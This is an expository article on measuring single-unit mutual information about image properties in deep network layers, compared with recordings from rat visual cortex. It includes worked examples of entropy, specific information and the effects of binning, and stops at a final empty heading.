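# Measuring how much information single units carry about image properties, and comparing the layers of deep networks

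## What it means for one unit to carry information

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long chain of simple numerical operations. Its basic part is the unit, which outputs one number for each input. Single-unit information measures how much knowing that number reduces uncertainty about a chosen property of the image, such as its brightness, the direction of its most prominent edge, or the category of the object it shows. The measure comes from information theory, a branch of probability theory that dates from the 1940s and was first used to study communication over noisy channels. Neuroscientists later applied it to recordings from nerve cells, and it was then adopted for artificial networks. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare the successive layers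 of an image-recognition network with successive areas of the rat's visual cortex, and the definitions below mostly follow that paper.

### Units, layers and receptive fields

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output for a given image is the unit's activation. Units at the same stage of the computation form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the last layer gives the desired answers.

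Most of the work on single-unit information in image recognition concerns convolutional networks. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces their design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire most for a bar at one angle and place, and less as the bar turns away from that angle. A plot of a cell's response against the angle, or any other property of the stimulus, is called a tuning curve. Similarly, a convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every location of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Pooling layers then shrink each map by keeping only the largest activation in every small section. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the network has fully connected layers, whose units take input from the whole preceding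 layer. The last of these layers has one unit for each category.

Here, a "unit" in a convolutional layer means one filter at one position, which gives one number for each image. Usage varies. *NeurFlow* (2025), a study of how groups of neurons interact, counts an entire feature map as one neuron, which gives a grid of numbers for each image.

A unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image. That patch is its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its activation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also uses the term for the elements of any earlier layer that can affect a unit, but in what follows it always refers to the image. For networks with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of the field:

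$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers up to and including the unit's own, $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the filter or window moves at each step. Two successive layers of 3×3 filters with stride 1 have receptive fields 3 and 5 pixels wide. A 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2 then raises the width to 6, and the next 3×3 layer raises it to 10, because one step in that layer spans two pixels of the image.

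The formula gives the theoretical receptive field, the largest area of the image that can affect a unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the center of this field, and that the effective field fills only a fraction of it. A researcher who computes average brightness over the whole theoretical field therefore gives full weight to pixels near the edge that barely affect the activation.

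### Entropy and mutual information

Call the chosen property the feature variable, $X$, and write $x$ for any one of its possible values. It may describe the patch in the unit's receptive field, as brightness does, or the whole image, as a category label does. Before anyone looks at the unit there is some uncertainty about $X$, and entropy puts a number on it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

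Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the value $x$, and the sum runs over all values. The logarithm has base 2, so the result is in bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to determine the value. If half the patches are bright and half are dark, one question is enough and the entropy is 1 bit. Four equally likely brightness levels require two questions, so the entropy is 2 bits. With 75 bright patches and 25 dark ones, the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits, because guessing "bright" is already right 75% of the time.

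Now let $Y$ be the unit's activation and $y$ one of its values. Once the activation is known, the uncertainty that remains about the feature is on average

$$H(X|Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(x|y)$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the feature value $x$ and the activation $y$ occur together, and $p(x|y)$ is the probability of $x$ among just those images that give the activation $y$. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

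$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction on the right compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the information is 0. The information is never negative, and it never exceeds the entropy of the feature or the entropy of the activation. A unit that is only ever on or off therefore carries at most 1 bit about anything.

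Suppose a researcher presents 100 patches to such a unit, 50 bright and 50 dark, with this result:

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright patches | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Dark patches | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If we treat these frequencies as exact probabilities, the entropy of the feature is 1 bit. When the unit is on, 40 of the 50 patches are bright, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the remaining uncertainty is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.72 bits. When the unit is off, the proportions are reversed and the remaining uncertainty is the same. The average is therefore also 0.72, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The second form of the formula gives the same result. The two cells with 40 patches contribute $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.25)$ each, about 0.54 together, and the two cells with 10 patches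 subtract about 0.26.

The result may look low. Anyone who guesses "bright" whenever this unit is on, and "dark" whenever it is off, is right 80 times in 100, and yet nearly three quarters of the uncertainty remains. (Timme and Lapish use the same table of probabilities for a pair of linked coins. They print 0.73 bits for the remaining uncertainty, where the exact value rounds to 0.72.)

In an ordinary trained network, the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between images other than brightness. A nerve cell may respond differently to two showings of the same picture, but the network always gives the same activation for the same image. The 10 dark patches that switch the unit on do so because they differ from the other dark patches in some other respect, perhaps in containing a sharp edge. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) lists the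 aspects of a stimulus that the chosen parameter leaves out among the sources of variability in real neurons. In a deterministic network, they are the only source. The information therefore depends on the set of images as well as on the unit. A different collection of photographs, with fewer sharp edges in its dark regions, would give the same unit a different score.

### What the measure picks up and what it leaves out

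Suppose a unit is on for the darkest and brightest of four equally likely brightness levels and off for the two in between. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, the average level is 2.5 whether the unit is on or off, so the correlation between level and activation is zero. But the unit still reduces uncertainty about the brightness level. The level's entropy is 2 bits, and knowing the unit's state leaves 1 bit, because only levels 1 and 4 are possible when it is on and only levels 2 and 3 when it is off. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the most an on/off unit can carry. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* shows a row of scatter plots with zero correlation and clearly positive information.

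*Applications of Information Theory to Analysis of Neural Data* (Schultz, Ince and Panzeri, 2015) describes the measure as sensitive to any relationship, not only linear ones, and this is its main attraction. A researcher need not assume that activation rises steadily with brightness, or that it peaks at one edge direction. The definition also doesn't involve a decoder, a second model trained to predict the feature from the activation. A decoder's success depends partly on its own form, and one that fitted a straight line to the four-level unit would find nothing. Researchers still have to make some choices, though. Activations are usually continuous numbers, and most studies sort them into bins, which affects the result.

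Because the measure is so general, its value tells us very little about the relationship. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, we know their activities are related to some extent, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Likewise, a unit that is on for dark patches and off for bright ones scores exactly as high as one that does the reverse. A unit that responds to edges also gets a positive score for brightness if bright patches in the image set tend to have more edges.

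A high score also does not establish that the rest of the network uses the signal. Mutual information is symmetric, $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$, so it does not indicate a direction of cause and effect, and it makes no reference to later layers. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) treats a response's sensitivity to a feature and its functionality, meaning its role in what the system goes on to do, as separate dimensions of representation. Mutual information with one feature bears on sensitivity, but establishing functionality requires an intervention, such as switching the unit off.

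### Information about a single feature value

Part of what the average conceals is easy to recover. Specific information concerns one feature value at a time:

$$I(x;Y) = \sum_{y} p(y|x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

This measure compares the activations when the feature has the value $x$ with the activations overall. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, applied it to neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques that responded mainly to faces. The information about a stimulus depended on how far the response to it lay above or below the neuron's average response, so a unit can also single out an image by responding weakly.

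Eguchi, Horii and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Reveal the Formation of Shared Representations*, applied the same quantity to artificial units and illustrate it with an imaginary unit that receives 100 handwritten examples of each of four letters:

| Letter | Low activation | Middle | High | Specific information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 17 | 80 | 1.097 |
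| B | 68 | 31 | 1 | 0.380 |
| C | 73 | 25 | 2 | 0.336 |
| D | 65 | 12 | 23 | 0.059 |

The mutual information is the average of the last column, weighted by how common each letter is. Here it is about 0.47 bits out of a possible 2. This average does not show that the unit is close to a detector for A and carries almost no information about D.

The gap widens with the number of possible values. Rolls and colleagues imagine a cell that responds to every showing of one stimulus out of 64 and never to the other 63. Its specific information is 6 bits, the maximum, for the preferred stimulus and about 0.02 bits for each of the others. The average is about 0.12 bits out of a possible 6. So a unit that perfectly detects one category among many gets a very low score for category as a whole, and a low average doesn't prove that a layer lacks sharply selective units.

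The terminology is not settled. Butts and Goldman use "specific information" for the reduction in uncertainty that follows from one particular response, and "stimulus-specific information" for the average of that reduction over the responses to one stimulus. In the letter table, stimulus-specific information is about 0.86 bits for A and 0.47 for D, whereas the formula above gives 1.10 and 0.06. Both measures average to the same mutual information, but they can differ widely for a single stimulus. Here "specific information" means the quantity that Rolls and colleagues used.

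### Three different questions about information in a network

Mutual information can measure how much information one unit carries about a property, how much its whole layer carries about that property, and how much of the entire input the layer preserves. These three quantities are easy to confuse, but they can differ. A layer that merely copied the image, with one unit for each pixel, would preserve the input completely and would therefore hold all the information in the image about the object's category. Yet no single pixel gives much indication of whether the picture shows a dog. A single unit that was on for dogs and off for everything else would be highly informative about the presence of a dog but useless for reconstructing the picture.

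*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) computes the mutual information between one neuron's activation and a yes/no label for a concept, in networks that process tabular data. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) computes it between a single neuron's spikes and the category of the input, in networks whose units emit discrete pulses. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Geiger (2018) studied networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and concluded that comparing such quantities across layers is ill-advised, which directly challenges the use of layer profiles.

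A layer's information about a property depends on all its activations taken together, and can be far larger than any one unit's share. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) treats each neuron as either active or silent and adds neurons to the group one at a time. In one case, 71 neurons together halved the uncertainty about the stimulus, and 513 brought the information to within 1% of the stimulus entropy. In *Color opponent receptive fields self-organize in a biophysical model of visual cortex*, Eguchi, Neymotin and Stringer (2014) computed single-cell and multiple-cell information separately, using different formulas. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) notes that a network can classify well only if each layer as a whole has high mutual information with the category label. This requirement does not apply to any individual unit.

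The information in a whole layer and the information in single units follow different rules as depth increases. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no operation on a signal can add information about its source. In a plain chain of layers, a later layer as a whole can therefore never hold more information about a property than an earlier one. Single-unit information is not subject to this limit, as Muratore and colleagues stress, because a unit can gather into one number what was previously spread over many. It can rise from layer to layer and fall again. A fall does not prove that the layer has lost information, since units that are individually uninformative may still determine the property jointly.

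The information bottleneck, a framework that Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015, addresses how much of the entire input a layer preserves. It characterises each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the output, which is difficult to measure. If every image in a set produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the image, so by definition the layer has preserved everything, however thoroughly it has scrambled the picture. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for realistic layers of many thousands of units, estimates depend heavily on the estimation method. The study instead trains restricted decoders to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, and it describes the result as closer to a measure of usable information than to Shannon's mutual information. The single-unit measure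 avoids much of this trouble because it needs only the joint frequencies of one activation and one feature.

### From images to a layer profile

To obtain a layer profile, a researcher passes a set of images through the network and records the activations of a sample of units in every layer. Muratore and colleagues used 1,500 images and 250 units per layer. For each unit and image, the researcher also computes the feature variable, usually from the patch inside that unit's receptive field. Sorting each unit's activations and feature values into bins gives a larger version of the table for bright and dark patches. The researcher uses this table to estimate the mutual information, corrects the estimate for the limited number of images, and divides it by the entropy of the feature to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The profile shows the average of these values over the sampled units in each layer,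 in order of depth.

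## How the measure was used on neurons in rat visual cortex

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To measure how much information a neuron's spikes carry about an image, researchers must decide what counts as its response. In 1987 Lance Optican and Barry Richmond studied neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the primate visual system. They compared the number of spikes that followed a black-and-white pattern with the time course of the firing, which they condensed into three numbers per trial, the first three principal components. They estimated that the time course carried about twice as much information about the pattern as the spike count did.

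Tovee, Rolls and colleagues (1993), in *Information Encoding and the Responses of Single Neurons*, studied the same question in face-selective neurons and corrected for the small number of trials, which inflates such estimates. After this correction, the first component, which follows the firing rate, supplied by far the most information, and the second and third added 18.8% and 8.4% on average. The time course still carried some extra information, since by the paper's figures a spike count over 400 ms gave roughly 60% of what the three components gave together. But a count over a well-placed 50 ms window gave, on average, up to 84% as much information as the 400 ms count.

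Rolls and colleagues used such counts for the 14 face-selective neurons they analysed in detail. On average, each neuron carried 0.36 bits, out of a possible 4.3, about which of 20 faces the monkey had seen. The amount depended heavily on the choice of pictures. One neuron carried only 0.24 bits about the 20 faces, because it fired strongly to 19 of them, but 0.93 bits about a set of 65 pictures that were mostly not faces. It hardly responded to the non-faces.

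Twenty years later, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, applied this approach to a series of brain areas. Stefano Panzeri, who helped develop the correction for limited trials, co-wrote both papers.

### The recordings and the stimuli

Visual signals enter the rat's cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1). The lateromedial (LM), laterointermediate (LI) and laterolateral (LL) areas lie beside it. Tafazoli and colleagues asked whether this row of areas works like the primate ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition. They analysed 771 recordings from 26 rats, with at least 131 in each area. They call these "units", and some are clusters of neighbouring cells that the electrodes could not separate. All are called neurons here to distinguish them from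 the units of a network.

To be included, each of the 771 neurons had to respond to at least one picture, and its spike counts had to carry significantly more information about the pictures than the same counts did after random shuffling. The averages therefore describe only informative neurons, whereas Muratore and colleagues drew their network units at random, without excluding uninformative ones.

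The researchers showed the rats ten computer-generated objects, each in 38 views that differed in position, size, rotation or brightness. Each picture appeared for 250 ms, followed by 250 ms of blank screen, and was shown about 26 times in a session. The rats were kept under anaesthesia so that the recordings stayed stable through so many repeats. For the information analysis, the researchers used 23 views of each object, or 230 stimuli in all. Eight of these views showed the object at each of eight positions, and the other 15 were shown at whichever of two standard positions was closer to the neuron's receptive field.

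Each neuron's response was the number of spikes it fired in a 150 ms window, starting when that neuron typically began to respond. The researchers sorted the counts into low, middle and high bins, with equal numbers of trials in each. With three bins, a neuron can score at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

To compute luminance, the researchers first mapped each neuron's receptive field by sweeping bars across a grid of 66 locations and averaging the spikes that each location evoked. They then multiplied the brightness of the stimulus at each location by the neuron's sensitivity there, so pixels at the edge of the field counted for little. They added the products and divided the sum by the value for a screen at full brightness. Finally, they sorted the 230 stimuli by luminance and divided them into 23 bins of ten.

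### Splitting the information into luminance and the rest

Let $S$ be the stimulus, meaning which of the 230 pictures is on the screen, $R$ the binned spike count, and $L$ the luminance bin. The total stimulus information is

$$I(R;S) = H(R) - H(R|S)$$

where $H(R|S)$ is the uncertainty about the count that remains even when we know exactly which picture the rat saw. For a given neuron, each picture has one luminance. Luminance is therefore a function of the stimulus, and anyone who knows $S$ already knows $L$, so that $H(R|S,L) = H(R|S)$. Subtracting and adding $H(R|L)$ splits the total in two:

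$$I(R;S) = \underbrace{H(R) - H(R|L)}_{I(R;L)} + \underbrace{H(R|L) - H(R|S)}_{I(R;S|L)}$$

The first term is the information about luminance. The second is the information about which of the ten pictures in a luminance bin the rat saw, averaged over the bins. Tafazoli and colleagues write the same quantity as $I(R;S'|L)$, where $S'$ stands for every attribute of the picture except luminance. If the screen's brightness had varied at random from trial to trial, luminance would not have been a function of the picture, and the two terms would have added up to the information about picture and luminance together, which can exceed $I(R;S)$.

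For example, a noiseless neuron might be shown four equally likely pictures: a bright square, a bright disc, a dark square and a dark disc. It fires only for the bright square. Its response has an entropy of 0.81 bits, all of which is information about the picture. If we know the picture is dark, the response is certain. If we know it is bright, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the average is 0.5 bits. Therefore 0.31 of the 0.81 bits concern luminance and the other 0.5 do not.

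The split credits luminance with information about any feature that varies with it. If the set had contained only bright squares and dark discs, for example, all the information from a neuron that responded only to shape would have been credited to luminance. Ince, Mazzoni and colleagues (2011), in *A novel test to determine the significance of neural selectivity*, deal with this problem in natural movies, where features such as contrast and orientation vary together, so that a response to one looks like a response to the other. Conditioning on luminance removes this error from the second term, apart from the effect of small differences in luminance within a bin. The error can still affect the first term, so a fall in $I(R;L)$ from one area to the next could include some loss of information about features that merely varied with luminance.

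### Less luminance and contrast information from V1 to LL

The median neuron carried about 0.12 bits about the stimulus in V1 and about 0.06 bits in LL, with a gradual decline in between. Identifying one picture among 230 takes 7.8 bits, so a typical V1 neuron removed only about 1.5% of the uncertainty.

Nearly all of the decline was in the luminance term. The luminance-independent share of the total had a median of about 0.5 in LL, roughly twice its value in V1, LM and LI. Combining the medians gives about 0.09 bits about luminance and 0.03 bits about everything else in V1, compared with about 0.03 bits for each in LL. These estimates are rough because the median of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the medians. LL neurons were thus more specialised than V1 neurons because they carried less information about luminance, with no increase in information about other properties.

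*Do rats see like we see?* (Rust, 2017), a commentary on the paper, describes the growing share as information about the object's shape. But that share includes information about any difference between pictures of similar luminance, including a shift of the same object to the left.

A simpler test supported the luminance result. Each object appeared at four brightness levels, and firing rose with brightness more steeply in V1 and LM than in LI and LL, where several neurons had nearly flat curves. Tafazoli and colleagues defined contrast as the standard deviation of the weighted luminance within the receptive field. They repeated the split for contrast using only stimuli that covered at least a tenth of the field. Information about contrast fell at every step from V1 to LL, and contrast-independent information was highest in LL.

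Something other than a change in tuning might explain the fall. Firing rates also dropped along the areas, and receptive fields grew, to a median of about 30 degrees of visual angle in LL, twice that in V1. When the researchers restricted the analysis to cleanly isolated neurons, firing rates no longer differed, but the luminance-independent share was still highest in LL. It was also highest there among neurons with matching receptive field sizes, and in both the upper and lower layers of the cortex. Anaesthesia is harder to rule out, since it can depress activity, especially in higher areas, and may have lowered the total in LL. But a general depression should reduce both terms, and the luminance-independent term changed little.

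### More information about the object, whatever the view

Object identity is also a function of the stimulus, so the same derivation splits the total information into information about the object, $I(R;O)$, and information about its particular view, $I(R;T|O)$. To compute $I(R;O)$ for each pair of objects, the researchers pooled a neuron's responses to all 23 views of each object. A high value means that the neuron distinguishes the two objects despite changes in position, size and other properties of the view.

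With all object pairs included, neurons in LM and LI carried more object information than those in V1 and LL, contrary to the expected hierarchy. This happened because some objects were brighter than others in nearly every view, so a neuron that responded only to brightness could distinguish them. The researchers then kept only pairs in which the dimmer object had at least 90% of the brighter one's average luminance, and luminance alone no longer carried information about the object. In these pairs, LL neurons carried about twice as much object information as V1 and LM neurons, and about 50% more than LI neurons. Object information as a share of all stimulus information was almost four times larger in LL than in V1 or LM.

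The rise along the pathway therefore depends on this restriction. Tafazoli and colleagues defend it by arguing that an object outside the laboratory appears under so many conditions that its brightness would not identify it. That is a good reason, but their main result still concerns a particular selection of object pairs.

Mutual information also counts patterns that a simple readout would miss, so the researchers fitted a single cut-off on the spike count for each neuron and object pair. They tested it on trials not used for fitting and computed the information between the true and predicted object. This score was about four times higher in LL than in V1 and LM. The share of object information that a single cut-off could recover rose from about 55% in V1 to 70% in LL.

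These single-neuron scores were a few thousandths of a bit, too small to matter for behaviour on their own. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on groups of up to 96 neurons. They combined neurons from separate sessions, so the data don't include any noise that neurons shared on the same trial. They could use only three object pairs, because the two objects had to be close in luminance for enough neurons in every area. The table gives the average accuracy on these pairs, where chance is 50%.

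| Area | Neurons recorded | Luminance-independent share of information | Accuracy with 96 neurons | Cortical surface relative to V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 228 | about 0.25 | about 66% | 100% |
| LM | 131 | about 0.25 | about 59% | 31% |
| LI | 260 | about 0.25 | about 68% | 3.5% |
| LL | 152 | about 0.5 | about 76% | 2.1% |

A harder test used one view of each object for training and all the other views for testing. Accuracy was nearly 60% in LL and barely above chance in the other areas. With a looser luminance limit and 23 pairs, LL still had the highest accuracy in both tests, but V1 now matched LI.

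LL's lead evidently depended on the form of its neurons' responses as well as the amount of information per neuron. Groups of 48 LL neurons outperformed groups of 96 from the other areas in all but one comparison, even though the larger groups had at least as much object information when summed over their neurons. More information per neuron also does not mean that LL as a whole holds more information. LL has a small fraction of V1's surface area, and Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the same information, or less, is concentrated in fewer cells.

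Other recordings from rats support the same conclusion. *Neural discriminability in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* compares neural responses with how well other rats told shapes apart. Pixel similarity accounted well for the responses in V1. Responses in higher areas matched the rats' behaviour better, and those in a temporal area called TO matched it best. Rust concludes that rats and primates may recognise objects in broadly similar ways, but leaves open whether the mechanisms are the same.

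### Trial noise in neurons and image content in networks

A rat neuron rarely gives the same spike count to every showing of a picture. Rolls and colleagues treat this variation as unrelated to the stimulus, and subtract it. Its size differs between areas: *Coding strategies in monkey V1 and inferior temporal cortices* reports that the variance of the count grows with its mean in both areas, and more steeply in V1. A neuron can therefore score low on luminance because it is unreliable, or because it responds to other things. Rearranging the definition of the second term separates these two causes:

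$$H(R|L) = H(R|S) + I(R;S|L)$$

The left side is the variation in the response that luminance does not explain. On the right side, the first term is trial noise and the second is the effect of other image content. Repeated showings make it possible to estimate these two terms separately.

In an ordinary trained network the same image always gives the same activation, so $H(R|S)$ is zero and only the second term remains. The on/off unit described earlier was on for 40 of 50 bright patches and 10 of 50 dark ones, and carried 0.28 bits about brightness. A neuron that fired 80% of the time when shown any bright patch and 20% of the time when shown any dark one would also carry 0.28 bits about brightness. But it would carry no other information about the patches, and the other 0.72 bits of its response entropy would be noise. For the network unit, those 0.72 bits are information about whatever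 else distinguishes the patches.

The total $I(R;S)$ was very useful in the rat, but it is not very informative about a network unit. A unit has no trial noise, so the total equals the entropy of its activation. If 1,500 images all produced different activations, the total for every unit would be $\log_2 1500$, or 10.6 bits, whether or not the network had been trained. Muratore and colleagues sorted the activations into 20 bins, which limits the total to 4.3 bits, but it then depends on how the activations spread over the bins, not on what the unit responds to. They instead measured information about one image property at a time, using a single activation per image. Repeating an image would add nothing, so a better estimate requires more images.

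Noise also limits how fine a difference a neuron can convey, because two pictures that evoke nearly the same average spike count are hard to tell apart on one trial. In a network unit, only the computer's numerical precision limits how small a difference between activations can be, until the activations are sorted into bins. The number and width of the bins therefore affect the unit's score in a way that has no exact counterpart in the brain.

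## Turning activations into an information estimate

The score of a network unit depends on the images, on the number that the researcher records as its activation, and on the bins. Muratore and colleagues worked with VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. For each layer and image property, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw 250 units at random from the layer.
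2. Present 1,500 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
3. Record each unit's activation for each photograph. In the convolutional layers, take it before the rectifier (ReLU), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Compute the feature variable for each photograph, such as the average brightness of the patch in the unit's receptive field.
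5. Divide the range of the unit's activations into 20 bins of equal width, and do the same for the feature variable. A category label needs no bins.
6. Count the photographs in each cell of the resulting 20 × 20 table.
7. Turn the counts into frequencies and put them into the formula for mutual information.

Let $N$ be the number of photographs, $n_{ab}$ the number in activation bin $a$ and feature bin $b$, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ the totals for those two bins. The estimate is

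$$\hat{I} = \sum_{a,b} \frac{n_{ab}}{N}\,\log_2 \frac{N\,n_{ab}}{n_a\,n_b}$$

Suppose 100 of the 1,500 photographs fall in one activation bin and 150 in one feature bin. If activation and feature were unrelated, about 10 photographs would fall in both. If 30 do, the fraction is 3 and the cell contributes $0.02 \times \log_2 3$, or about 0.03 bits. The sum over all 400 cells is the plug-in estimate, which still needs a correction for the limited number of photographs.

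### Which number to record

The rectifier removes the difference between an activation of −5 and one of −1, because both become 0. By the data processing inequality, the rectifier cannot increase a unit's exact information. The loss can be large. If half the activations are negative and the rest fill the other 19 bins evenly, the binned activation has an entropy of about 3.1 bits, compared with 4.3 for an even spread over 20 bins. If 90% are negative, the entropy is about 0.9 bits.

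Binned estimates, however, can break this rule. If the activations run from −5 to 5, the rectifier halves the range, so the width of each of the 20 bins falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Positive activations that shared a bin can now fall into different bins, which can raise the score. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, makes the same point about whole layers, where estimates can violate the data processing inequality even though the true quantities cannot.

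Activations recorded before the rectifier include variation among negative values that the next layer never receives. Recording after the rectifier captures what the unit passes on, but some units may then be at zero for every image. Muratore and colleagues report that their trends were largely the same either way. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) also averaged single-unit information over each layer, in a seven-layer network that classifies which way a cartoon bird is facing. The study used 5,000 images and left out units that responded to none of them. Silent units carry no information, so leaving them out raises the average, by a quarter if a fifth of the layer is silent. The silent fraction varied from layer to layer, so the exclusion can change the shape of a layer profile as well as its height.

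Researchers must also choose which value to take from the filter's feature map. Muratore and colleagues used the value at a single position, so each activation corresponded to a fixed patch of the image. The largest value on the map would instead indicate whether the filter's preferred pattern occurs anywhere in the image. This suits measuring information about category, since a dog may be anywhere in the picture, but the value no longer corresponds to the brightness or edge direction of any fixed patch.

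Taking the maximum can also hide differences between photographs. Suppose a filter responds at 1% of positions, each independently of the others. On a map of 400 positions, it will respond somewhere in 98% of photographs, so whether it responds anywhere carries at most 0.13 bits about anything. Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018), in *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks*, treated an entire filter as the unit when they measured information about the labels of handwritten digits, so their scores measure something different from scores for single positions.

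### Equal-width and equally filled bins

Equal-width bins work badly when a few activations are much larger than the rest. Take a unit whose activations run from 0 to 10, with 99% of them between 0 and 1. Each of 20 equal bins is 0.5 wide, so 1,485 of the 1,500 photographs fall in the first two bins and only 15 in the other 18. At best, the first two bins hold equal numbers and each of the 15 remaining photographs has a bin to itself. The entropy of the binned activation is then

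$$2 \times 0.495\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.495} + \frac{15}{1500}\,\log_2 1500 \approx 1.00 + 0.11 = 1.11 \text{ bits}$$

The unit cannot score higher than this for any property. Other bins would give the same activations a different ceiling:

| Bins for the activation | Photographs between 0 and 1 | Highest possible score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of equal width | half below 0.5, half above | 1.11 |
| 20 of equal width | ten times as many below 0.5 as above | 0.55 |
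| 200 of equal width | evenly spread | 4.40 |
| 20 equally filled | any spread without repeated values | 4.32 |
| 2 equally filled | any spread without repeated values | 1.00 |

Suppose this unit's activation always rises with brightness, and each of the 20 brightness bins holds 75 photographs. With equally filled activation bins, the estimate is 4.32 bits, the entire entropy of the feature. With equal-width bins, it is at most 1.11 bits, about a quarter of the entropy.

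*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found a related problem in networks with rectifiers. The largest activations differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. If the bins cover one range for the whole network, all the activations of some layers can fall in the lowest bin. Muratore and colleagues describe a separate activation distribution for each unit, and fitting the bins to each unit's own range avoids this problem.

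They do not remove the effect of the distribution's shape. For 1,500 values from a bell curve, 20 equal-width bins typically give an entropy of about 3.7 bits, compared with at most 1.1 for the unit above. If activations in deeper layers have longer tails, their scores can fall even though the units follow brightness as closely as those in earlier layers. A decline across layers measured with equal-width bins is therefore more convincing if it also appears with equally filled bins.

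Several methodological papers prefer bins that each hold the same number of samples. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends them even for bell-shaped data, because with equal-width bins the outermost ones hold so few samples. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) considers adaptive bins much better than fixed ones, although some systematic error remains. Rectified activations need special treatment, since a unit that is at zero for 90% of photographs cannot fill 20 bins equally. Chelombiev and colleagues counted each repeated value only once when they set the bin boundaries, so all the zeros fell in one bin.

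But equally filled bins can hide a rare, strong response. Suppose the 15 photographs with activations above 1 are the only pictures of dogs in the set. The entropy of "dog or not" is 0.081 bits, and the equal-width bins preserve all of it, since every dog lies outside the first two bins. With equally filled bins, the 15 dogs share the top bin with 60 other photographs, and the information falls to 0.045 bits. Equal-width bins are therefore the better choice for a unit that detects one category, even though they worked badly for brightness.

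### Two bins or twenty

Splitting the activations at their median limits the score to 1 bit, but the loss is often modest. If activation and brightness both follow bell curves and have a weak linear relation, two activation bins keep $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information. Splitting the feature in two is riskier. The earlier unit, which is on only for the darkest and brightest of four levels, would then score zero because it is on for half of the dark patches and half of the bright ones.

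Coarse bins can make the information estimate too low, because with unlimited images, dividing the bins further would either raise the information or leave it unchanged. Small samples push the estimate upward through chance differences between cells. With 1,500 images, a 20 × 20 table has fewer than four images per cell on average.

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested this trade-off on artificial data whose true information was known. Each data point paired a label with a number, and the bins held equal numbers of points. The estimate was too high when the bins held too few points and too low when they held too many. In sets of 10,000 points, the best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for another, although the labels were equally common in both. The best size depended on the shape of the distributions, which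 a researcher generally doesn't know beforehand.

Hukari, Cotroneo and Salmelin (2026), in *Estimating Mutual Information and Pearson Correlation on Neural Evoked Responses*, choose the number of bins with Doane's rule, a rule of thumb based on the sample size and the skewness of the data. For 1,500 values with no skew, their printed formula gives about 8 bins, and the more common form, with base-2 logarithms, gives about 12. The rule gives more bins for skewed data, so 20 bins is fairly fine for 1,500 images but not unreasonable.

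### Why information about the whole image has no useful value

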